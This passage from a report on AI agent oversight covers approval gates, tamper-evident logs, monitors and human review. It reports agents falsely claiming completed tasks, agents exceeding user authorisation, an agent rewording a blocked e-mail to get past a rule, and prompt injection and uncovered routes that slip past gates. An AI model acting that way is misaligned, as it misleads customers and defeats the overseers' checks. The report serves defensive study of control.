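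A gate can also combine the two methods. In the system by Hempel and colleagues, fixed rules decide first, and they released 83% of harmless actions without consulting a language model. The model decides the uncertain cases, but it cannot override a refusal by the rules. If the model fails to answer, the gate refuses the action.

The model that judges actions is still a weak point, because it has to read untrusted text to do so. Hempel and colleagues tested their gate with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, against an attacker that kept rewriting its instructions to get past the gate. The attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% for an unprotected agent. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had asked the agent to follow a document, and the judging model mistook the attacker's text in that document for the user's wishes.

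### How much delay a gate adds

The papers measure delay in different ways, on different machines, so their figures show only its rough size.

| Source | Time for the check | Effect on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | Median under 1 millisecond per decision | From under 7% to 104% longer, depending on the test |
| Hempel and colleagues | About 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per web request | 17.7% more text for models to process, or 33.6% under attack |
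| McCann | Median of 0.23 milliseconds for an action with the check, 0.24 without | Not reported |

The check takes very little time compared with the model's own work. Most of the delay comes from the steps around it. In tests by Palumbo and colleagues, tasks took longer partly because agents needed extra steps after a refusal. Calling a second model takes longer than applying a fixed rule, and waiting for a person takes longer still. Sistla and colleagues report that tracing every command slowed their experiments considerably, and suggest using a faster tracing tool.

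A delay of a few milliseconds makes no difference to someone buying a fund, but a firm whose agents trade on small, short-lived price movements would have to measure the delay on its own systems.

### Routes around the gate

A gate cannot stop an action that does not pass through it. McCann argues that even a small gap in coverage becomes serious over a long task. If each action independently has a 1% chance of taking an uncovered route, the chance that at least one of *n* actions does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. McCann makes this argument about monitors, but the arithmetic is the same for a gate.

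The formula assumes that each action's route is independent of the previous one's. This isn't true of real agents, because an agent that finds a convenient tool tends to keep using it. Suppose three firms have agents that take 100 actions per task, with an average of 1% of actions not covered.

| How the uncovered actions occur | Tasks with at least one |
|---|---|
| One task in 100 runs entirely through an old tool outside the gate | 1% |
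| Each action has an independent 1% chance | 63% |
| The last step of every task is outside the gate | 100% |

All three firms have the same number of uncovered actions, an average of one per task. The assumption of independence affects only how those actions are spread across tasks. The 63% figure is therefore one possibility within a wide range, and a firm needs records of its own agents' behaviour to know where in that range it falls.

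McCann also assumes that a monitor covering 99% of the possible routes has a 1% chance of missing each action, but that chance depends on how often the agent takes the uncovered routes. In ordinary work, an agent may never take one, so the chance could be close to zero. An attacker looking for a way round the gate will try to steer the agent to an uncovered route, and the chance could then be close to 100%.

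An uncovered action may be harmless. If a task of 100 actions includes about one uncovered action, and one uncovered action in 1,000 breaks a rule, the task has only about a 0.1% chance of an uncovered breach. But a firm that runs 10,000 such tasks a month should expect about ten breaches a month.

One reply to McCann is to add more checks, so that one catches what another misses. He accepts that this makes many systems safe enough, but argues that each extra check costs more and catches less than the last, and that the risk never reaches zero. Extra checks also can't stop an action that takes a route none of them covers.

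McCann proposes building the system so that the agent's program can only describe actions, while a single checkpoint carries them out. He argues that a firm must choose this structure before it builds the system, and that most existing agent software would need rebuilding.

Hempel and colleagues offer a way to close the gaps without rebuilding the agent. They run it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose connections to the user's files and the network all pass through the gate. If the agent writes its own program to send e-mail, the message still has to pass through the gate. This weakens McCann's claim that existing agents need rebuilding. However, precise rules are harder to write because the gate receives file operations and web requests instead of a labelled action such as "buy this fund". The benchmarks also used simulated tools, so the attack results did not test the virtual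 machine.

The investor's firm has an easier task, because to protect her money it only has to cover every route by which money can move. If the broker accepts orders only from the program that checks authorisations, an agent that writes its own ordering function still can't use it to buy anything. The firm then has to look for other ways to place an order, such as a second set of broker credentials, a telephone dealing desk or another agent with permission to trade.

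The firm can test whether it has found every route around the gate by comparing the broker's list of completed trades with the gate's list of authorisations. Any trade without a matching authorisation went around the gate. The comparison cannot undo that trade, but the firm can use it to identify which route to close.

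## Keeping a record the agent cannot rewrite

Comparing the broker's trades with the gate's authorisations works only if nobody has tampered with the gate's list. An agent that can write to the list could buy a fund through another route and add a matching authorisation afterwards, and the comparison would show no mismatch. An employee with access could do the same to hide a mistake. The firm therefore needs a log that nobody can change without leaving evidence.

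Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular question about an agent.

### What to record, and who should write it

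The log needs enough detail for an outsider to work out what happened and whether the rules allowed it. The table shows what the firm would record for the investor's smaller order, 12,500 euros of a fund that is 80% shares.

| What to record | Entry for this order | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12,500 euros of the fund, her account, the broker | The gate, copying the agent's form |
| Inputs as received | 50,000 euros in shares out of 200,000, no pending orders, and the data feed's figure of 80% shares | The gate |
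| Rule version | The mandate in force that day, with its 30% limit | The gate |
| Verdict | Approved, because her shares come to 30% | The gate |
| Approver | The manager's name and signature, if the order needed one | The approval system |
| Execution result | Amount bought, price, time and the broker's reference | The broker |

The gate has to save a copy of its inputs because they may change. If the feed's supplier later corrects the fund's entry, an investigator who looks it up will find a different figure from the one the gate used.

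The table omits the agent's own account of what it did because, if the agent has a bug or is following planted instructions, the same program that misbehaves also writes the account. The firm can keep the account, but only as evidence of what the agent claimed.

The gate belongs to the firm, so a client who distrusts the firm may want a record from someone else. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt for it. The receipt lists the agent, the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of what the service received and sent back. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue such receipts. A broker's ordinary trade confirmation, sent directly to the client, already provides some of the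 same information.

The log should also include refused orders. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an e-mail, is blocked by a rule, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who saw only the final e-mail could not tell whether the agent had simply sent a message or had worked around the rule. Similarly, the firm should record that the investor's agent first asked for 40,000 euros.

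A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If it omits each order's amount, for example, nobody can use the log to check the 30% limit. Zhao found this kind of gap in a draft standard for agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. As of September 2026, the draft's seven minimum fields included the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient.

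### Hash chains

The kind of hash that ties an approval to its order can also protect a log. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes, however long the input is, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

To build a hash chain, the firm first fixes a format for log entries, including the order of the fields and the way to write numbers and dates. Otherwise two programs could compute different hashes for the same entry. It then hashes the first entry, joins the result to the second entry, hashes the two together, and continues in the same way:

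h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁ + entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂ + entry 3)

Here H is the hash function and "+" means placing one piece of data after another. If someone changes the amount in entry 2, h₂ changes, and so does every hash after it. Deleting an entry or swapping two entries also changes the later hashes.

Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can edit entries unnoticed. At level 1, the system only allows new entries to be added. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, so that outsiders can verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

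Nian and colleagues tested a level 3 log in Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and records the decision. Across 1,000 calls, the check added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. They built Aegis themselves and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed agent.

### Merkle trees

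Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow. To confirm that entry 1 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the auditor has to work through all the others. A Merkle tree makes this much faster by combining the hashes in pairs.

Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The firm hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then computes ab = H(a + b) and cd = H(c + d), and combines those into root = H(ab + cd), which depends on every entry.

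To prove that C is in the log, the firm gives the auditor C itself, the hashes d and ab, and C's position. She computes c = H(C), then cd = H(c + d), then H(ab + cd), and compares the result with the root. If they match, C was in the log when the firm computed the root. She never sees A, B or D, so the firm can prove to the investor that her order is in the log without revealing other clients' orders.

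With four entries, the proof needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million entries is just under 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so the proof for a log that size needs at most 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and the position adds a few more.

If a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the last one can move up to the next level unpaired. Before hashing, the program should put one marker in front of each entry and a different one in front of each pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

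### Lodging the root with an outsider

Hashes alone do not reveal tampering by someone who controls the whole log. An employee could change entry 2, recompute every later hash and produce a chain or tree with no visible flaw. To make such changes detectable, the firm regularly sends the latest root to an outside party, such as its auditor. If the employee then rewrites an old entry, the recomputed root won't match the auditor's copy.

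When a new root arrives, the auditor should also check that the old entries are still in place. If yesterday's log had 5,000 entries, she can recompute the root of the first 5,000 entries in today's log and compare it with yesterday's root.

Entries made since the last root was lodged are unprotected. If a firm lodges a root once a day, an employee has up to a day to rewrite an entry, so the firm may want to lodge one every few minutes. This need not be expensive. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner stored a root on a low-cost blockchain after every 100 events, for $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about a quarter of a cent per root. Each blockchain record contains the 32-byte root and a pointer to the previous record, but none of the events.

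The firm must not be able to pressure or impersonate the outside party. A dishonest firm might also keep two logs and give two auditors different roots. Figuera's design guards against this by having several independent witnesses sign the public log's root.

### What a valid log proves

An auditor wants to know whether each entry is unaltered, whether the log is complete, who wrote each entry and whether its content is true. A "tamper-proof" log does not necessarily answer all four questions, though people often assume it does.

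The hashes and the root lodged with the auditor show whether an entry has been altered. If someone changes 40,000 euros to 12,500 after the auditor receives the root, the hashes no longer match.

The hashes cannot prove that the log is complete. They expose the removal of an entry that was in the log when the firm lodged the root, but not the absence of an entry that nobody wrote. If the agent buys a fund through a telephone dealing desk that doesn't report to the gate, the log has no entry for the purchase and every hash is still correct.

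Digital signatures identify the author of an entry, as long as the signing keys are safe. A thief with the gate's key can sign false entries and backdate them to before the theft. Figuera therefore goes by the time the public log accepted a receipt, which the thief cannot change.

None of this ensures that the record is accurate. If the data feed wrongly lists a share fund as a debt fund, the gate will record and sign the wrong description.

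### Testing whether the log is complete

To check that the agent's record is complete, the firm needs a second record that the agent does not write and in which every relevant action must appear. This could be the bank statement for payments, the broker's records for trades, or the hospital's main records system for changes to a patient's file. Zhao recommends checking that each entry in either record appears in the other, and comparing the details of the entries as well as their number.

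| Order | Gate's log | Broker's record | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 12,500 euros, sent | 12,500 euros bought | The records agree |
| 102 | 8,000 euros, sent | Nothing | The order failed or is pending, or the entry is false |
| 103 | Nothing | 6,000 euros bought | The order went around the gate, or the log lost the entry |
| 104 | 5,000 euros, sent | 50,000 euros bought | Someone changed the order, or the broker made a mistake |

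A firm that looked only for broker trades without a log entry would find order 103 but miss order 102. If it compared only the number of entries, it would find three in each record and miss both orders.

Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every e-mail with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The auditor has the agent's log, the approval server's log and the mail gateway's log. For one e-mail, all three agree. For another, the agent's log records that the user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server's log has no approval for the message. If the server's log is complete, that one e-mail disproves the claim. For a third, a storage migration lost the server's log for that hour, so the auditor cannot tell whether a person approved the e-mail.

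Confirming the claim is harder than disproving it. The auditor would need evidence that the gateway's log covers every such e-mail, and would then have to find a valid approval for each one.

Some actions leave no trace in anyone else's records. If an agent reads a confidential file and uses what it learned in its advice, no bank or broker can confirm that it did so. Similarly, an agent in Figuera's design generates no receipts if it never calls an outside service.

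Without a log, investigators can only partly reconstruct events. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. It attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent in groups of four to six. In a harsher test with all agent identifiers removed, a related measure of accuracy was only 22–24%. The method also cannot show whether anyone broke a rule.

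### Recording what the agent remembered

Suppose the investor tells the agent in March that she does not want to own tobacco companies. By June the conversation is too long for the model, so the program that runs the model replaces the older part with a summary that leaves out her request. The agent then buys a fund that holds tobacco shares. The purchase is within the 30% limit, and a log of tool calls would contain nothing unusual.

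*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes recording every transfer of information into, out of and within the agent's memory. It identifies eight kinds of transfer, including reading a web page, summarising a conversation, saving something to long-term memory, handing a task to another agent and returning to an earlier state after an error. For each transfer, the program that runs the model records where the information came from, how far to trust it, and hashes of the input and output. For a summary, the program also records which of the user's instructions were kept.

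They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault, such as a lost instruction or an approval used twice.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected, out of 120 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 |
| Standard trace of the agent's steps | 28 | 42 |
| Memory transfers, fixed checks only | 110 | 0 |
| Memory transfers, with model checks added | 118 | 0 |

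The fixed checks missed only instructions whose meaning changed when the summary reworded them, so the full version adds a language model to compare meanings. The same records also showed which step caused the fault in 118 of the 120 faulty runs, while the log of tool calls showed it in 20.

Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that occur in memory transfers, so a log of tool calls was bound to do badly. The results do not show how common such faults are in practice. Recording takes little time or storage. The median time was 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer and 82 microseconds for summaries, not counting the model's checks. A record averaged 524 bytes.

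The program that runs the model writes these records, so they are weaker evidence than the gate's or the broker's records. Shah and Kathrotia assume that no attacker has taken over that program and that the operator does not rewrite the log. An agent might also use a channel that the program doesn't record.

### Protecting the log from the cloud provider

Many firms run their agents on a cloud provider's computers, and someone who controls those computers could alter the log or replace it with an older copy. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that uses special processors to keep the provider out. The processor encrypts the memory in which the agents, the gate and the log-writing program run. Agents have the lowest of three privilege levels, so they cannot reach the programs that check their actions and write the log. A counter that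 only goes up exposes any attempt to substitute an older copy of stored data.

The hardware also signs a report of the software it has loaded. An auditor can use the report to confirm that a log came from a genuine copy of Omega.

Checking an action against the rules took 39.8 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the model's response time. The signed reports took longer, at 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, but the system can reuse most of them. The success rate of five kinds of attack fell from 90–100% to zero, although for one kind this depended on the user refusing to confirm the action.

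Bodea and colleagues did not measure the log's overhead separately. Their prototype also lacked the privilege levels, so they could only estimate that this protection would add no more than 0.03% to a task's running time. The tests therefore don't show that the full design keeps an agent away from the log.

### Rerunning a decision

With the inputs and the rule version on file, an auditor can repeat the gate's decision. For the investor's order, she should again calculate 30% in shares and reach the same verdict. If her verdict differs from the recorded one, either the gate misapplied the rule or the log is missing an input, such as a pending order.

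In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored records were enough to reconstruct what an agent had done. Their gate saves the reasons for each decision along with the agent's actions, and a separate program uses these records to rebuild a graph of events. The rebuilt graph matched the live one in all 63 scenarios on both platforms they tried.

A check that uses only fixed rules gives the same answer every time. A language model may give a different answer when an auditor runs it again, so the firm should save the model's version, its full prompt and its output. The auditor can then examine the model's reasoning even if she can't reproduce its answer.

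If the firm discovers an error in its data, it can also rerun every past decision that used the wrong figure, with the corrected one in its place, to find out which orders the gate should have refused.

### Privacy and retention

A log that lets outsiders reconstruct every decision contains a lot of personal information. The firm can keep names, account numbers and full conversations in a separate store with restricted access, and put only their hashes in the log.

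An ordinary hash does not hide short or predictable data. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes, which mix in a secret key so that an outsider without the key can't test guesses.

Separate storage also lets the firm delete personal details without breaking the hash chain, because the hashes stay in place. But nobody can rerun a decision once its inputs are gone, so the firm should keep those inputs for at least as long as a client can complain or a regulator can ask about the trade. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with data protection rules such as the EU's GDPR, which limit the personal data a firm may keep. They do not show which privacy methods would preserve enough detail for an audit.

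If an agent saves a fact from a conversation to its long-term memory and uses it two years later, an auditor will need the original conversation to trace where the fact came from. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping such conversations for as long as the memory exists.

Text records take up little space: a run with 1,000 transfers produces about half a megabyte of them, at 524 bytes each, not counting the stored conversations. An agent that works by looking at a screen needs far more space because the firm has to keep the screenshots, and 1,000 of them can take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. Saving only the relevant part of each screen, or blacking out personal details first, reduces both the storage needed and the privacy risk.

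## Watching the agent and deciding what people review

A log records what the agent did, but a monitor, either a person or software, has to read it in time to act. The firm has to decide what kind of monitor to use and which alarms people should review.

### Four kinds of watcher

| Watcher | What it can detect | Cost of one check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Faults that someone can define in advance | Microseconds to milliseconds of computing | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
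| Statistical alarm | Changes from past behaviour, or a resemblance to past faults | About a millisecond, plus the work of labelling examples | Faults that look normal, and faults in unfamiliar work |
| Second language model | Whether an action fits what the client asked for | Seconds, plus the model's fee | False claims that sound confident, and errors it shares with the agent |
| Person | Context that is missing from the records | Minutes of someone's working day | Rare faults among many routine cases |

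Fixed rules are the cheapest way to monitor an agent. Khurana's monitor for data processing uses them and calls no language model. It checks for sudden changes in the number of rows, a jump in missing values and excessive cost, so it can catch a filter that deletes 95% of the rows without causing an error message.

A badly written rule can be worse than none. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that made an agent withhold answers it had reason to doubt. The monitor took a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's own model. In one test, 56% of the agent's answers were wrong, so about 56% of answers withheld at random would also be wrong. With one set of rules, 85% of the withheld answers were wrong. With another, only 24% were, partly because its rule for spotting numbers also picked up list numbering and parts of dates.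 The paper concludes that the monitor is a low-compute filter for one type of failure, errors in running tools.

Statistical alarms can detect that an agent is getting worse without identifying which actions are wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) estimates how often a deployed model errs by combining a few human labels with labels from a language model. When the researchers switched to harder questions partway through a test, the method raised the alarm sooner than with human labels alone, and the false alarm rate stayed below the preset limit of 15%.

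Other statistical monitors score each run separately. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task when it has not. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that it has refunded $686 when the database shows no refund. False success accounted for 616 of 1,730 failed runs on a benchmark of simulated customer service. Advani trained a simple detector on the words that tend to accompany false success, and also asked five language models to judge whether the agent had completed its task.

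Given one false success and one real success, the detector rated the false one as more suspicious about 83% of the time. The best language model did so 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The language models tended to rate a run as successful when the agent confidently announced success. They also took about 4 seconds per run, while the detector took about 1 millisecond.

Advani also reports that when each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the detector's test but nearly half of those in the model's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs in the model's test could have found only about a fifth of the false successes. Newer models have since overtaken Claude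 Sonnet 4.5.

The detector needs new examples for each kind of work. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell from about 83% to between 66% and 70%. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome raised a version of it to between 79% and 83%. Neither the detector nor the models checked the database, which would have shown the actual outcome, just as the broker's record would show whether the investor's agent had bought a fund.

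### When an expected record is missing

A fixed rule can also require something to happen, such as a manager's approval before a large order. Comparing events with a written specification in this way is called specification-based monitoring. Unlike a breach of a simple limit, a missing approval is ambiguous, because either nobody approved the order or the system that reports approvals has stopped working.

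Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, a draft from September 2026, proposes keeping these possibilities apart. The firm first writes each expectation down, stating which event must happen, who must perform it, what triggers it, when it is due and which source must report it. The monitor then answers two questions separately:

- Does a record match the expectation? The answer can be true, false or unknown.
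- Could the monitor have seen the event? Visibility is sufficient only if every required source was working and covered this kind of event throughout the period, with no known gaps and no doubt about identities or times.

Together the answers give one of four states: Observed, Unobserved, Violated or Unknown.

Suppose the firm requires a manager to approve any order above 10,000 euros before it goes to the broker. The investor's order for 12,500 euros goes out at 10:02.

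| What the monitor finds | Visibility | State of the approval |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approved this order at 9:58 | Sufficient | Observed |
| No approval, and the approval system was working all morning | Sufficient | Unobserved |
| An approval signed at 10:07, after the order had gone out | Sufficient | Violated |
| No approval, and the approval system sent nothing between 9:50 and 10:05 | Insufficient | Unknown |

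A monitor that reacted only to bad records would raise no alarm in the last case. Under Brömme's scheme, the approval stays Unknown when no record arrives, so the firm knows to investigate. It can ask the staff who run the approval system to recover the missing records. If the approval turns up later, the monitor changes the state to Observed but keeps the earlier state in its history.

"Unobserved" means that the monitor should have received a record of the approval and didn't. The manager might still have given it by telephone, so someone needs to ask the manager. Brömme also separates the strength of evidence from the seriousness of the possible harm. Weak evidence about a very large transfer may deserve attention before strong evidence of a late signature on a small one.

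Two sources may also contradict each other. If the agent's log lists the order as approved by the manager and the approval system lists it as not approved, the monitor reports the conflict separately. The approval stays Unknown unless the firm has already decided which source to use.

Brömme suggests reporting the share of expected events that the monitor observed. If 40 approvals are due in a day and the monitor observes 34, with one Unobserved and five Unknown, the share is 34 / 40, or 85%. Leaving out the five Unknown cases would raise it to 34 / 35, or 97%, and hide the outage.

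Brömme proposes the scheme but has not tested it, so nobody knows how many faults it would catch, how many false alarms it would raise or how much it would cost to run. The scheme also depends on the firm writing good expectations, because a harmful action that breaks none of them raises no alarm.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

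Real alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 = 199.8

That makes about 209 alarms a day, of which 4.5% are real. If each takes five minutes to review, the firm needs more than two full-time staff to do about 17 hours of review a day.

Companies rarely publish the error rates of the monitors they use. OpenAI described the monitoring of its internal coding agents in March 2026, and Anthropic has published detailed figures for auto mode, the model-based gate in Claude Code. A gate's error rates matter in the same way as a monitor's.

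Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The quick first pass flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. The slower second pass over the flagged calls cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate's model detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

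The table applies these rates to the same 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and shows the effect of two improvements to the first monitor.

| Monitor | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 209 | 9.5 | 4.5% | 17 hours |
| 100% detection, 2% false alarms | 210 | 10 | 4.8% | 17 hours |
| 95% detection, 0.2% false alarms | 29 | 9.5 | 32% | 2.5 hours |
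| Anthropic's first pass alone | 858 | 9.3 | 1.1% | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's two passes together | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 4 hours |

Cutting false alarms by 90% would save reviewers more than 14 hours a day, while catching every harmful action would hardly reduce their workload. Anthropic's second pass saves even more time, but it misses about one more harmful action a day.

Anthropic's system sends each refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. The system calls in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session.

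Anthropic reported these figures about its own product. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The company later compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

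### How well people review

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if 10 in 10,000 were harmful. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence that people approve by habit. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

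People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of that difference may reflect taste, since a user can dislike a plan that is safe.

Badly designed approval prompts make reviewing harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both.

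Reviewers may also trust a wrong suggestion over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

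The system in that experiment was simulated, and people may behave differently in ordinary work. A randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias among physicians seeing real patients. The notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's assessment were almost indistinguishable from the notes of those who hadn't, so there was no sign that they had simply copied it. But the trial did not plant wrong assessments, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught any.

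Reviewers can also lose the skills they need to check an agent's work after relying on it for a long time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on an argument Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A portfolio manager who has approved an agent's choices for two years may no longer be good at choosing funds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can fall behind the agents long before any failure reveals it.

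Sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the safest policy sent 72% of actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% for a policy that sent every action.

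This follows from Turan's assumption about how people tire, which he did not test on real reviewers. He also chose difficult actions, and 83 of the 125 needed approval or a block. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the best share to review would probably be far below 72%.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several ways to keep reviewers alert. Besides forming their own view first, reviewers can review related actions in batches, take compulsory breaks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. The firm can plant known errors among the cases and give anyone who misses them a rest or more training. It can also watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays steady. Reviewers should not benefit from approving an action or be given targets that reward speed.

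Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on earlier research and did not test whether these measures work for people overseeing agents. They acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that a firm could misuse the data to judge performance. Staff might also learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a case open for five minutes without reading it.

### What review costs

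Human review can cost more than running the agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, made up another 20 to 25%. McKinsey does not explain how it calculated these shares, which exclude fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. It notes that tasks such as writing code use far more tokens.

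If the estimate is right, halving review would cut variable costs by 35 to 37.5%, while halving token prices would cut them by only 10 to 12.5%. A firm therefore has a strong incentive to cut review. McKinsey suggests redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person. In a bank's process for taking on new customers, it expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs.

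### Choosing what reaches a person

Pan argues that a bank should choose which cases people review based on the effect on the customer, the value at risk, whether the bank can reverse the action and how uncertain the case is. His examples of cases that may need human review include a suspected fraud, a rejected loan and a large transfer to a new recipient. The last example adds another factor, novelty, which matters because past results provide little evidence about an action the agent has never taken.

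These criteria fit into a simple calculation. A review is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss it would cause, *r* is the chance that the reviewer would catch it, and *c* is the cost of the review. Value and irreversibility increase *L*, while novelty and uncertainty increase *p*. Fatigue reduces *r*.

Suppose a five-minute review costs 5 euros and the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions.

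| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Expected saving | Review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine order | 0.1% | 2,000 euros | 1 euro | No |
| Same order after an alarm | 4.5% | 2,000 euros | 45 euros | Yes |
| Same alarm, but the firm can undo the order for 50 euros | 4.5% | 50 euros | 1.13 euros | No |
| Large transfer that nobody can undo | 0.1% | 40,000 euros | 20 euros | Yes |

The firm will often have to guess these numbers, but even rough guesses help it rank cases. If reviewers have four hours a day, they can handle 48 cases, and the firm can give them the 48 with the highest expected savings. Each extra case tires the reviewer and lowers *r* for the next one, so the firm shouldn't fill every available minute. A regulator may require some approvals whatever the result of the calculation.

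People disagree about which actions are risky, so the firm needs written criteria. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the 125 actions. The cautious reviewer considered 45 safe to run without approval, and the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. Human reviewers might differ more or less, but without a written rule the decision would depend on who was on duty.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how some developers divide actions into levels. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to approve an action or to take over and change its details.

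The investor's firm could use similar levels. An order for 500 euros of a fund she already owns would go through once the gate approves it, and a reviewer could look at a day's worth of such orders together. An order would wait for a manager if it exceeded 10,000 euros, if it was the first purchase of a new type of fund, or if two sources disagreed about the fund's contents.

For each order waiting for review, the screen should show its effect, such as "shares rise from 25% to 30% of her money, limit 30%", instead of the raw tool call. The manager can then judge the purchase quickly, although the figures are only as reliable as the data feed.

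## Confirming facts with sources the agent does not control

The manager who reviews the order sees the same screen whether the data feed's entry for the investor's fund is right or wrong. To check the entry, the firm has to ask somebody who knows what the fund holds.

### Why watching the agent is not enough

Many monitors read only the agent's context, meaning its instructions, the results of its tool calls and the text the model has written so far. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) prove a limit on such monitors, which they call the observability bound. They compare two versions of a task that differ in a single fact, which decides whether an action is allowed. Until that fact enters the agent's context, the monitor does no better than chance at telling the forbidden action from the permitted one.

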